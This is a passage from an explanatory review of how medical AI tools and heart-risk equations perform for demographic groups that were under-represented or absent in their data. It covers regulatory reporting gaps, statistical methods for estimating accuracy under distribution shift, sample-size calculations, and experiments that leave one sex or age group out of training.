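S is the sensitivity for everyone and x is the group's share of the patients. They apply this to Lunit Insight CXR, a product that reads chest X-rays and the one with the most studies. Its average sensitivity was 84%, and women made up 47% of patients on average:

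S_min = 1 − 0.16 / 0.47 ≈ 66%

The product's sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the typical share of Asian patients in studies that recorded race, the formula gives a negative number, so the product could have missed every case in that group. A group's share of patients therefore gives a useful minimum sensitivity for women but not for a small minority. Strictly, x should be the group's share of the patients who have the disease, which studies report less often than its share of all patients.

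Even when a study reports results by group, it may include too few people in each group to measure accuracy precisely. Walston and colleagues examined 21 datasets for testing software that detects tuberculosis. They calculated that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points for each sex takes at least 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis. If one participant in ten has the disease, the study needs 2,798 participants. One of the studies had 1,232. By this standard, 14 of the 21 datasets may be too small to compare even men with women.

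Outside the United States, reviewers often have less information. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) identified 36 AI products for analysing eye images approved in the European Union, Australia or the United States. Only the FDA published the evidence behind its approvals, so for most products Ong and colleagues had to look for journal articles. They found none for seven of the 36. For the others they found 192 groups of test patients. Ethnicity was recorded for 21% of these groups, while age and sex were each recorded for about half.

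*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the package inserts of all 20 radiology AI products approved in Japan by the end of 2024. None gave the age, sex and nationality or ethnicity of the people in the main performance test, and 16 gave only the number of cases. Three inserts named the country the cases came from, which was Japan for only one product. A product for finding lung nodules was tested on 232 American cases, and one for breast ultrasound was tested on 230 Taiwanese cases.

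For those two products, the published test apparently included nobody living in Japan, so a Japanese hospital has to assume that the results apply to its own patients. Japanese regulators may have seen further evidence, since Kikuchi and colleagues looked only at the inserts. They chose inserts because doctors are likely to consult them first, so the study is a good measure of what doctors learn but not of what companies tested.

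### Skin colour in open image collections

Developers also build systems from public datasets, which researchers can examine directly instead of relying on a company's description. A 2021 review by Wen, Khan and colleagues, *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, found 21 such datasets containing 106,950 images.

According to MDedge's *AI*, a news report on the review, only 2,436 of the images came with the patient's Fitzpatrick skin type, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Ten of those showed type V skin and one showed type VI. The Hospitalist reports that two datasets recorded ethnicity, for 1,585 images, none of which showed a person of African, Afro-Caribbean or South Asian background.

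At least 11 of the 106,950 images show the two darkest skin types, but the full count is unknown because nearly 98% of the images have no recorded skin type. If the unlabelled images had the same mix as the labelled ones, the total would be about 480. The true number could be higher or lower than that, since the datasets that record skin type aren't a random selection.

Wen and colleagues also relied on the countries where the images came from to conclude that darker-skinned people were severely underrepresented. This evidence makes it much more likely that images of darker-skinned people are missing than that they exist without skin-tone labels. Researchers could partly check this by grading the skin in the photographs, although lighting would make the grades less reliable. Nobody can check patients' ages this way when an FDA summary leaves the ages out.

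The review is five years old and covers only public images. Companies' private collections may have a better or worse mix of skin types. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of clinical AI models, notes that many use proprietary data, which makes their results hard for outsiders to verify. It also found that disclosure of patients' gender and race was more common for models published in the United States than for those published elsewhere, though still not common enough.

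### Missing groups in research on fairness

Algorithmic fairness researchers are the people most likely to worry about small groups, so their own work is a useful test of how often groups are left out. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* examined 280 experiments in 142 publications, which drew on 36 tabular datasets. Its best-documented case is COMPAS, the criminal-justice dataset that Ramineni and colleagues used, which sorts people into six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and "other".

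Of the 69 publications that used COMPAS, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how the researchers handled race. In 38 of them the researchers deleted some groups, and in 20 they merged groups. Only one kept all six categories, and it was the only one that kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. In 53 publications the researchers ended up with just two groups, most often by keeping African-American and Caucasian defendants and discarding everyone else.

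The evidence here is much firmer than for medical devices. Even if all ten unclear publications had kept every group, 58 of the 69 (84%) would still have dropped or merged some. The people in those groups were in the original records, so the researchers could have included them without collecting more data.

There was a statistical excuse for leaving out Asian and Native American defendants, because the records contain very few of them. The study proposes developing better ways to report the uncertainty in results for small groups. It also suggests that convenience may have played a part, since many fairness methods are easier to apply and compare when there are only two groups.

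The study compiled a list of attributes that human-rights and anti-discrimination laws protect, and checked which of them the 36 datasets recorded. None recorded religion or political belief. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment in the survey used that information to check for unfairness. Official categories also hide some groups. The US government, for instance, has classified people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white.

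Most of the publications date from 2021 or earlier. In papers from two major conferences in 2023, the study found only isolated experiments on disability, sexual orientation or wealth, and none on religion. The counts cover only academic research, so they show how researchers test the methods that companies might use to look for unfairness, not how companies prepare their data. A method that has only compared two groups may not work well on six, let alone on the 18 combinations of race and sex in the census data that Tomar used.

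Decisions about who counts as a group can also change which system looks fairest. Nine papers used records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing and prepared the data in seven different ways. For example, they used two versions of the records, and they differed in whether they compared customers by age, job or marital status and in where they divided young from old. The study trained 13 models on each of the seven resulting datasets and ranked them. Rankings by how well the models predicted customers' decisions were similar across datasets, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings by fairness had an average correlation of 0.04, so the fairest model on one dataset could be among the least fair on another.

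Many researchers leave out such details, which makes their results hard to interpret. In 9% of the experiments that involved a prediction, the study couldn't establish which protected characteristics the researchers had used. Analysis code was available for only 39% of all the experiments.

Clear documentation can also be wrong. In ten of 22 publications that used the German Credit dataset, researchers reported extracting each person's sex or gender from a column that doesn't contain enough information to determine it. An auditor who relied on those ten papers would have recorded women as a tested group.

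## Whether accuracy can be estimated for a group with no data

Published tests leave out many groups, and developers cannot calculate a system's accuracy for a missing group from their existing data alone. They also have to make an assumption about how the group resembles the people they tested. They can usually check that assumption only by testing members of the group, though this test can be quite small.

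### Two worlds that fit the same records

Suppose a hospital tests skin-cancer software on 1,000 patients with light skin and uses biopsies to find out who had cancer. It also has photographs of 200 patients with dark skin and the software's result for each, but no biopsies. The hospital's records would be the same whether the software was right about all 200 or wrong about all 200. Based on those records alone, its accuracy for patients with dark skin could be anything from 0% to 100%.

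Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. They consider a developer who knows all the inputs and outcomes in the tested population, but only the inputs in the new one. Even such a developer can work out an arbitrary system's accuracy in the new population only by making assumptions that leave one possible relationship between inputs and outcomes there. Knowing that relationship would also be enough to write down the best possible predictor. In general, then, estimating a system's accuracy for a group without outcome data is as hard as building the best model for that group.

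Few people would find the second world plausible, because they expect a tumour to look at least somewhat similar on different people. That expectation comes from knowledge about skin cancer that isn't in the hospital's records. Every method of estimating accuracy for a missing group relies on outside knowledge of this kind.

Testing a model on more populations doesn't necessarily show how accurate it will be for a group with no data. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, consider diagnostic tools that developers train at well-funded hospitals and doctors then use on rural patients. If all the hospitals serve identical populations and rural patients are very different, adding another hospital gives the developer no new information about rural patients. Dwork and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. The developer rules out every model that does badly at any of the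 hospitals, then picks one that will do nearly as well on rural patients as the worst of the remaining models would. This guarantee is strong if all the remaining models work well on rural patients, but it allows a bad failure if some of them would fail badly there.

### Reweighting the people in the test

The most common assumption is that the link between inputs and outcome is the same for everyone, and that the missing group G differs only in how common each kind of input is. A developer can then estimate the error rate for G by giving more weight to tested people whose inputs are common in G:

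risk for G = E[w(x) × loss], with w(x) = p_G(x) / p(x)

Here x is a person's inputs, and the loss is 1 if the system is wrong about that person and 0 if it is right. p_G(x) is the share of G with those inputs, p(x) is the share of the development data with them, and E is the average over the development data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this method, called importance weighting, and notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume an unchanged link.

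Suppose a body-fat scale counts as wrong when it is more than three percentage points out, and the only input that matters is whether a person's body mass index (BMI) is below 25:

| | BMI below 25 | BMI 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of development data | 80% | 20% |
| Share of G | 40% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.5 | 3 |
| Error rate in development data | 10% | 25% |

The scale's error rate in the development data is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 25% = 13%. The estimate for G is:

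0.8 × 0.5 × 10% + 0.2 × 3 × 25% = 4% + 15% = 19%

The developer has estimated the error rate for G without scanning any of its members. This requires the two populations to overlap, meaning every kind of input found in G also appears in the development data. If the development data included nobody with a BMI of 25 or over, the weight for 60% of G would require dividing by zero. The developer would know only that the error rate was 10% for the other 40%, so the error rate for G could be anywhere from 4% to 64%. The sample for the Geneva body-fat equation stopped at a BMI of 33.8, so reweighting it can't give an error rate for people above that.

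Overlap can also be too small to be useful. If 5 of 500 people in the development data had a BMI of 25 or over, each of them would get a weight of 60, and the estimate for most of G would depend on those five people.

Reweighting also fails if the link between inputs and errors is different in G. Suppose G consists of trans men who take testosterone and whose scale profiles are set to female. Reweighting matches each of them to women in the development data with the same height, weight and electrical readings, and assumes that the equation is wrong equally often for both. The Geneva equation's standard error is 1.72 kg of fat-free mass. If its errors follow a bell curve, about 22% of its estimates should be more than 2.1 kg out, which is three percentage points of body fat for a 70 kg person. Suppose also that testosterone leaves a trans man with 2 kg more lean tissue, on average, than a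 woman with the same readings. About 49% of the group's estimates would then be more than 2.1 kg out. Reweighting would still predict 22%, because hormone status isn't among the inputs.

A developer could add hormone status to the inputs. This would make it more plausible that the link between inputs and outcome is the same for everyone with the same inputs. But if nobody in the development data is known to take testosterone, the data would no longer overlap with the group that does. Adding inputs often creates this trade-off for groups missing from the data.

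In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) distinguish covariate shift, where groups differ only in their inputs, from outcome shift, where an unrecorded factor changes how inputs relate to outcomes. They recommend that auditors state which kind of difference they assume and use weighted estimates to explain gaps between groups. Checking that assumption requires outcome data for both groups.

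Unrecorded factors can also affect who gets into the data. In Rambachan and Roth's *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020), police officers decide whom to search partly based on behaviour that they don't record. A model trained on these searches will tend to overestimate how many people in the general population carry contraband, because officers searched people who were acting suspiciously. Reweighting by age or location wouldn't fix this, since people of the same age in the same place may have behaved differently.

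If officers are biased against Black people, they search them on weaker suspicion, so the Black people they search are more like Black people in general. Rambachan and Roth show that the model then overestimates less for Black people than it would if the officers were unbiased. They don't claim that biased data is harmless, and the result reverses if the model is trained to predict the officers' decisions instead of what the searches found.

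A developer may face both problems at once. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses intensive-care records from several hospitals, where some outcomes are known only for patients whose doctors ordered a particular blood test, and the patients also differ between hospitals. Correcting for only the missing tests or only the differences between hospitals could give a misleading estimate of a model's performance at a new hospital.

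### Different assumptions, different answers

Even when developers have a great deal of data, their choice of assumption can change the estimate. Garg and colleagues show this with a mathematical example. In a simpler one, a test declares everyone with a certain symptom to be ill. Half of the people in the development data are ill. The symptom occurs in 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy people, so the test is right 80% of the time. Nobody in G has a diagnosis, but 84% of them have the symptom.

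One possibility is that the symptom means the same thing in G as elsewhere. In the development data, 75% of people with the symptom are ill and 87.5% of those without it are healthy, so the test's accuracy for G is:

0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%

Alternatively, the illness may simply be more common in G and cause the symptom as often as it does elsewhere. In that case 90% of G must be ill for 84% to have the symptom, and the accuracy is:

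0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%

Both explanations fit all the data. The test is slightly worse for G than for the people in the development data under one explanation, and clearly better under the other. Knowing how the illness works might give the developer a reason to prefer one, but otherwise the developer needs diagnoses for some members of G.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves a related result about training. A developer who wants a model to suit a new population can reweight the training data to resemble it. The paper shows that reweighting can greatly improve the model on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the available data look identical for both tasks.

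### A bound with a term nobody can check

Another approach is to look for an upper limit on the error rate instead of an estimate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a well-known limit of this kind. For any model h from a given family of models:

ε_G(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + 4√[(2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ

ε_S(h) is the model's error rate in the population the developer sampled, and ε_G(h) is its error rate in G.

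The term d measures how much the rate at which two models disagree with each other can differ between the two populations. It is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of models in the family. Calculating d requires only people's inputs, and developers can approximate it by training a model to tell members of the two populations apart.

The square-root term allows for chance variation in the samples. It depends on the number of people m sampled from each population, the flexibility D of the model family, and the small probability δ that the limit fails to hold.

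λ is the lowest combined error that any single model in the family could achieve, adding its error rate in one population to its error rate in the other. If λ is small, at least one model works well for both.

Suppose G has the same mix of inputs as the tested people, so that d is zero. If the link between inputs and outcome is also the same, λ could be close to zero, and the limit for G is close to the error rate the developer measured. If the link is reversed in G, a model that is right for 90% of the tested people is wrong for 90% of G. The two error rates add up to 100% for every model, so λ is 100% and the limit permits any error rate. The developer can't tell these cases apart without outcomes for G, because λ includes the best shared model's error rate in G. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a developer with enough labelled data to estimate λ accurately would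 not need to adapt a model from another population.

In their experiment, they assumed that λ was negligible. They trained models to recognise positive and negative Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. The assumption was reasonable because reviewers mostly use the same words to praise a book as to praise a shirt. It would be much harder to defend for a body-fat equation applied to people on hormone therapy.

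The limit is also loose. Ben-David and colleagues had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product, and their model family had a flexibility of 1,601. With 5,000 reviews and δ of 5%, the square-root term is about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues left this term out and used the theory only to predict which populations would be harder to transfer to. The predictions were fairly good, since models trained on more distant products made more errors.

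### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data

Many AI models attach a confidence score to each prediction. Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, uses these scores to estimate a model's accuracy on a new population. Suppose a model is right for 80% of a labelled sample from the original population. The developer finds the score that 80% of its predictions on that sample exceed, then checks what share of its predictions for the new population exceed the same score. If 65% do, the model's estimated accuracy there is 65%.

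The method estimated accuracy on new versions of the ImageNet photo collection to within about one percentage point on average. It did worse on subgroups missing from the training data. To test this, Garg and colleagues used image collections in which a model learns a broad category from some of its members and then has to recognise others, much as if it learned what a dog is from some breeds and then met new ones. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points:

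| Image collection | Subgroups in the training data | New subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

The other methods tested did even worse. For example, using the model's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy gave an error of 26 points for new subgroups in Living-17.

Another approach compares many models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models which did better on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data, often in a nearly straight-line relationship. A developer could use that line to predict how a new model would do. But the prediction works only if the line's parameters are known, as *Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes, and estimating them normally requires labelled data from the new population. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes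 estimating the line without those labels, using the rate at which two models agree with each other, which often follows much the same line.

The relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data isn't reliable, though. Miller and colleagues found it was weaker in some cases, including on a dataset of tissue images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse it, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on unfamiliar data.

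*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing ten of these methods on 29 datasets. Each method ranked a set of models by accuracy without seeing any labels. Yu and colleagues counted a method as effective if its ranking had a correlation above 0.7 with the true one. Nine of the ten methods were effective on two sets of artificially blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs.

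Three other datasets were used to test the models on subgroups for which they tend to do badly. One method was effective for waterbirds photographed on land, none for blond men, and one for women with disease visible on chest X-rays. For the X-rays, six of the ten methods had negative correlations, so they tended to rate worse models more highly.

Yu and colleagues trace this to shortcuts. Most of the blond people in the celebrity photographs were women, so the models learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently classified blond men as not blond. A method that relies on the model's confidence will miss this kind of mistake. The same methods worked reasonably well when Yu and colleagues defined subgroups that involved no such shortcut.

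This test is probably harsher than most real cases. All the women in the X-ray subgroup were ill, so accuracy there was just the share of cases a model caught, and a method based on confidence would overestimate the accuracy of a model that confidently called them healthy. A real missing group would include healthy people too. But the three subgroups were not chosen for being absent from the training data, and a group that is truly absent could be harder to assess.

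Newer tools do better within stated limits. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents one called MOVAL, which adjusts a model's confidence separately for each type of answer. Its accuracy estimates for classification tasks were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. Its sensitivity estimates were still off by 15.8 points.

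Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for changes of equipment, such as a hospital using a different scanner. They tell users to make sure the new patients come from regions and demographic groups similar to those of the original patients, which rules out its use for a missing group. They state that accuracy can't be worked out from unlabelled data without further assumptions, and recommend checking a small labelled sample when the new population differs more severely.

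Ranking several models is easier than measuring how accurate one of them is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without labels. Its best ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true one, which means it only swapped one neighbouring pair. This would help a hospital choose a model, but the best of the six could still be inaccurate for a particular group.

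*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) had similar success at choosing between models that classify blood cells, as long as each type of cell was equally common in the sample. When some types were much more common than others, the method that had done best failed consistently. This is a serious weakness because a missing group may well have a different mix of diseases.

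*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that most of these methods rely only on evidence from the model being evaluated. It proposes also using a second, more general model. This should help when the general model was trained on data from people like those in the missing group, but nobody can be sure it does without testing on that group.

### How many labelled cases are enough

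If a system is wrong for 5% of a group, the chance that it is right for 59 randomly chosen members in a row is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. A developer who tests 59 randomly chosen members and finds no errors can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate for the group is below 5%. As a rule of thumb, a test of n people with no errors supports an error rate below about 3/n.

Even a system that is wrong for only 2% of the group has about a 70% chance of failing this test, which requires it to get all 59 people right. A developer who wants to allow for one error needs to test 93 people to support the same conclusion, and should choose the sample size and the number of errors allowed before starting.

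Smaller samples leave a lot of uncertainty, but much less than no sample at all:

| People tested | 95% interval for accuracy if the system is right for 80% of them | Highest plausible error rate if it makes no errors (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 44% to 97% | 26% |
| 25 | 59% to 93% | 11% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 3% |

Testing a system on ten people from a group can't show that it works well for that group, but it can usually reveal a very high error rate. If the system is wrong for half the group, a random sample of ten has about a 1% chance of producing at most one error.

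Small samples are more informative when the system produces a measurement, because each person shows how large the error is as well as whether there is one. If the Geneva equation's errors varied as much among trans men as in its original sample, comparing it with a reference method in ten trans men would give its average error to within about 1.2 kg, which is enough to detect the 2 kg bias in the earlier example. With 25 people, the margin would be about 0.7 kg.

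Testing a finished system on a group takes far fewer people than training a model for it. Dwork and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a labelled sample from the new population doesn't reduce the amount of data a developer needs from the original populations until the sample is nearly large enough to train a model by itself. That size grows with the flexibility of the model family. The figure of 59 for testing is the same for a simple equation and a large neural network.

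As with the tuberculosis software, only patients who have the disease count toward sensitivity. If one in ten of the patients with dark skin whom a hospital examines has skin cancer, it must examine about 590 to find 59 cases.

The calculations also assume that the researcher samples people from the group at random and counts each person once. Ten photographs of one patient are closer to one case than to ten. If a researcher recruits 59 trans men from a single clinic, the result applies to men who attend that clinic. It may not apply to men who buy hormones without a prescription or who avoid doctors, because the sample includes none of them.

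## Whether systems do worse for groups they never contained

Researchers have tested many systems on groups missing from the development data. Some train one model with a group's data and another without it, then compare the two. This isolates the effect of the omission, but it works only for groups that the dataset already contains. Others test a finished system on people from groups that were never in its data. This is closer to real exclusion, but the new people usually also differ in hospital, equipment or decade. Both kinds of study probably over-represent groups for which researchers expected systems to do worse.

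### Training without one sex

The best-known experiment on leaving a group out of training data is in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labeled for 14 diseases. They trained neural networks on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were of women. The male and female sets had the same number of cases of each disease, so differences in how common each disease was couldn't explain the result. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

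Models trained only on men did worse on women, and models trained only on women did worse on men. The pattern held for three network designs and for a second collection, CheXpert. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the less common sex, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced training. The balanced model did about as well on each sex as a model trained on that sex alone.

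Larrazabal and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and report very small p-values. Because those splits reuse the same patients, the p-values show that the effect is consistent within a collection but are much weaker evidence that it would appear elsewhere.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, redid the analysis on the same two collections but kept only one image per patient. Some patients had as many as 184 X-rays, so a few people could have dominated the training. They trained on 0%, 50% or 100% women, with ten splits for each disease. The proportion of women still mattered, strongly for some diseases, but no longer explained most of the gaps. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the NIH models did better on men even when the training set contained only women. On CheXpert, the same disease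 showed the opposite pattern.

Breast tissue can hide part of the lungs, so it was one possible cause of the gap between men and women. Weng and colleagues cropped the lower two fifths off every image, but the gap remained. They then trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only when they tested on the NIH images, whichever collection they had trained on, so something about the NIH patients or labels was producing it.

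Weng and colleagues didn't find out what that was, but *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) suggests a candidate. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. Models in that study were more likely to call a lung healthy if there was no drain, and did worse on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain yet. If drains are more common among the men with collapsed lungs in one collection than among the women, a model that relies on drains will seem better at diagnosing men.

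Studies that compare the sexes without changing the training mix can't separate these causes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women on CheXpert, and links the gap to men making up 65.6% of the images. It also reports a gap on PadChest, a Spanish collection, with 0.958 for men and 0.913 for women. But women make up 52% of the PadChest images counted in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), so the share of women in a collection is at best a partial guide to how well a model reads their X-rays.

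### Small, uneven and reversed effects

Later omission experiments have covered other organs and other groups, and their results vary a good deal more than the 2020 study would suggest.

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained models to outline abdominal organs on CT scans, using two public datasets with 1,582 people in total. They scored each outline by its overlap with a reference outline. In one dataset, models trained only on women scored about 6% lower on men's kidneys than models trained only on men, but models trained only on men showed no similar loss on women's kidneys. In the other dataset, models trained only on men scored 1.25% higher on women's left kidneys than models trained only on women, a statistically significant difference.

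Čevora and colleagues suspect that variety among kidneys matters more than the patients' sex. In the dataset with the 6% loss, men's kidneys varied more in volume, with a standard deviation of 80 ml against 69 ml for women's. A model trained on a wide range of kidney volumes could work on a narrower range, but not the reverse. This hypothesis comes from two datasets, though it would explain why leaving out one sex can hurt performance while leaving out the other can have no effect.

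Skin images showed a similar asymmetry. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell malignant lesions from benign ones on seven mixes, from all men to all women, with 3,528 images in each training set and a test set balanced by sex. After training on men alone, or on 95% men, the basic model did substantially worse on women. After training on women alone, it did somewhat worse on men. With 95% women and 5% men, or about 176 images of men, it did equally well on both. Results by age followed a different pattern, with the youngest patients getting the best results whether the training set leaned young or old. Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had only five runs per mix, so the smaller differences may be noise.

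Leaving a group out of the training data can make no difference to a model's accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) retrained the final layer of models for chest X-rays, skin images and toxic online comments, varying one group's share of the retraining data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Their X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the retraining data included any. Their skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining data included none from that source. For most groups, the effect was between these two.

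These effects are probably smaller than those of real exclusion, because Alloula and colleagues first trained each model on a random sample that included every group. When they trained from scratch instead, the effects were up to ten times as steep.

Models that learned from a very large image collection before seeing any medical task may depend even less predictably on who is in the final training set. Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, adapted such models using only patients under 60, only patients of 60 or over, or both. One task was spotting an enlarged heart on PadChest X-rays. The table shows the average precision, where 1 is perfect, of a model specialised in chest X-rays on a test set of all ages:

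| Training patients | 100 positive examples | 500 positive examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 only | 0.596 | 0.670 |
| 60 or over only | 0.643 | 0.655 |
| Mixed ages | 0.538 | 0.654 |

An enlarged heart was about seven times as common in the older patients (6.2% against 0.9%), so most of the sick people in the test were probably over 60. Yet with 500 examples, the model adapted only on younger people did slightly better. With the same data, the results for a general-purpose image model shifted the other way, in favour of training on older patients. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues measured the uncertainty from the choice of test patients but not from retraining the model, so some of these reversals might disappear if the model were retrained. The table does rule out a simple rule that a model adapted without a group will do worse.

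### Heart-risk equations and the people they left out

Heart-risk equations have a longer record, because researchers have spent decades testing them on people they weren't fitted to. An equation can rank people wrongly, putting someone at low risk above someone at high risk, or it can rank them correctly and still get the size of the risk wrong. Doctors need both the ranking and the size to be right, since they decide on treatment partly by whether the predicted risk passes a threshold.

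The Framingham Heart Study fitted its equations to a white, middle-class population in Massachusetts. They have roughly this form:

risk = 1 − S₀^exp(β·(x − x̄))

Here x is a person's risk factors, such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, and x̄ is the average of those factors in the population. β holds the weight of each factor. S₀ is the share of people with average risk factors who stay free of heart disease over the period.

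In *Validation of the Framingham coronary heart disease prediction scores* (2001), Ralph D'Agostino and colleagues tested the equations on 23,424 people from six other American studies. The five-year predictions worked reasonably well for White men and women and for Black men and women, who were missing from the original data. The predictions were systematically too high for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women.

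For those three groups, the error came mostly from x̄ and S₀, and the weights carried over. Suppose a person's risk factors make the exponential term equal to 2. If S₀ is 0.95, the equation gives a risk of 1 − 0.95² = 9.8%. If people with average risk factors in the new population have half the risk, S₀ is 0.975 and the correct figure is 4.9%, so the unadjusted equation gives about twice the correct risk. When D'Agostino and colleagues replaced x̄ and S₀ with local values, a step called recalibration, the equations worked well.

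The Framingham risk score, developed in middle-aged people, predicted coronary heart disease poorly in older adults, whether they were Black or White. *Framingham Risk Score and Alternatives for Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease* followed 2,193 Black and White adults with an average age of 73.5 for eight years, during which 351 had a coronary event. The score underestimated risk by 51% in women and 8% in men. It also ranked people poorly by risk, with a C-index (a measure similar to the AUC) of about 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing.

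Exclusion does not seem to explain the poor ranking. When the researchers refitted the equation to the older people themselves, it ranked them about as badly. The usual risk factors evidently distinguish less well between people in their seventies, so including them in the original study would have corrected the size of the predictions but not the ranking.

In 2013 two American heart associations replaced Framingham with new equations, set out in *2013 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Assessment of Cardiovascular Risk* (Goff, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues, 2013). The equations had separate versions for White and African-American men and women. For everyone else, the guideline said that doctors may consider using the White version. The Hospitalist lists this advice as grade E, "expert opinion", which the guideline reserves for cases where the evidence is insufficient, unclear or conflicting.

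Guideline Central's *AHA Cholesterol Guidelines 2018* (2018) still recommends the White version for Asian Americans, but notes that it may underestimate risk in South Asians and overestimate it in East Asians. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, a study of two cohorts in Singapore, found that the White version overestimated risk among Chinese and Malay people. Recalibration improved its predictions.

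The groups with their own equations weren't served much better, however. MDedge's *Pooled cohort risk equations might overestimate CVD risk* describes a study of adults without diabetes in a large American health system, where the equations substantially overestimated five-year risk to a similar degree in White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and Hispanic patients. The equations also ranked people by risk no worse in groups without their own equation. *Data on coronary artery calcium score performance and cardiovascular risk reclassification* reports that the equations' C-index was 0.734 for both White and Chinese American participants, 0.800 for Hispanic participants and 0.707 for African Americans, who had their own equation. Only 20 of the Chinese participants had an event, so their figure is imprecise.

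The American College of Cardiology's *Study Looks at CV Risk Scores For Multiethnic Population* (2015) reports an objection from defenders of the 2013 equations that one critical study had inflated the overestimate by including Chinese and Hispanic Americans. The objection is fair as to the size of the error in White and Black people, but it is a poor defence of the equations in practice, because the guideline had suggested using them for Chinese and Hispanic Americans.

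The newest American equations, called PREVENT, don't use race at all. The American Heart Association derived them from 3.2 million adults, of whom *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* says 3% were Asian, 5% Hispanic and 13% Black. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, groups, checked them against ten years of records for 542,848 members of a Californian health system. The base version uses standard risk factors. The full version can add a blood-sugar test, a urine test and neighbourhood deprivation. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that predicted and observed risk match, and a higher ratio means that the equation overestimates:

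| Group | People | C-index (base) | Predicted ÷ observed (base) | Predicted ÷ observed (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.764 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Asian, all | 110,855 | 0.773 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 0.806 | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 0.760 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 0.748 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 0.738 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.757 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

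The equations ranked people by risk about as well in the scarce groups as among White people. The base version overestimated risk for Korean adults by 39%, but the full version underestimated risk by 37% for White adults, the best-represented group.

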